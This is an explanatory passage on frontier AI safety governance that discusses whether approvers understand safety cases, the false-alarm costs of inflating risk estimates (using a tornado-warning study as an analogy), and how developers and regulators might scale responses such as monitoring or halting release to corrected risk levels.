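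Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that nobody may understand some safety cases, because people now write them in a hurry and with AI tools that can produce a coherent argument no human has thought through. They propose that whoever approves a model should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they do not understand. They have designed tests of this understanding for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on real decision makers. It would be useful to record the approver's predictions in a public log.

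### The cost of correcting too much

Suppose a developer assesses 100 models, five of which are dangerous. Its original method raises an alarm about three of the five and about five safe models. After it multiplies every estimate by a large factor, it raises an alarm about all five dangerous models and 45 safe ones. If managers act on every alarm, they stop five dangerous models instead of three. But nine in ten alarms are false, and if managers start ignoring half of the alarms, they will stop only 2.5 dangerous models on average.

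False tornado warnings seem to make people take later warnings less seriously. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. People can see when no tornado comes, but a developer that holds back a model may never learn whether the warning was false, so its staff could lose faith in good warnings too.

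Corrections can also add up by accident if the developer, an evaluator and a regulator each apply their own. Each should publish the uncorrected estimate and the correction separately. Separate figures also keep the log accurate, because the uncorrected estimate is the one to compare with what happens.

A developer can match its response to the size of the corrected risk. More monitoring is inexpensive enough that even a fairly low probability of harm can justify it. Halting a model's release requires a higher probability because it also delays whatever good the model would do. A developer that halts on weak evidence may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which would leave the public no safer. A regulator can make this less likely by applying the same correction to every company.
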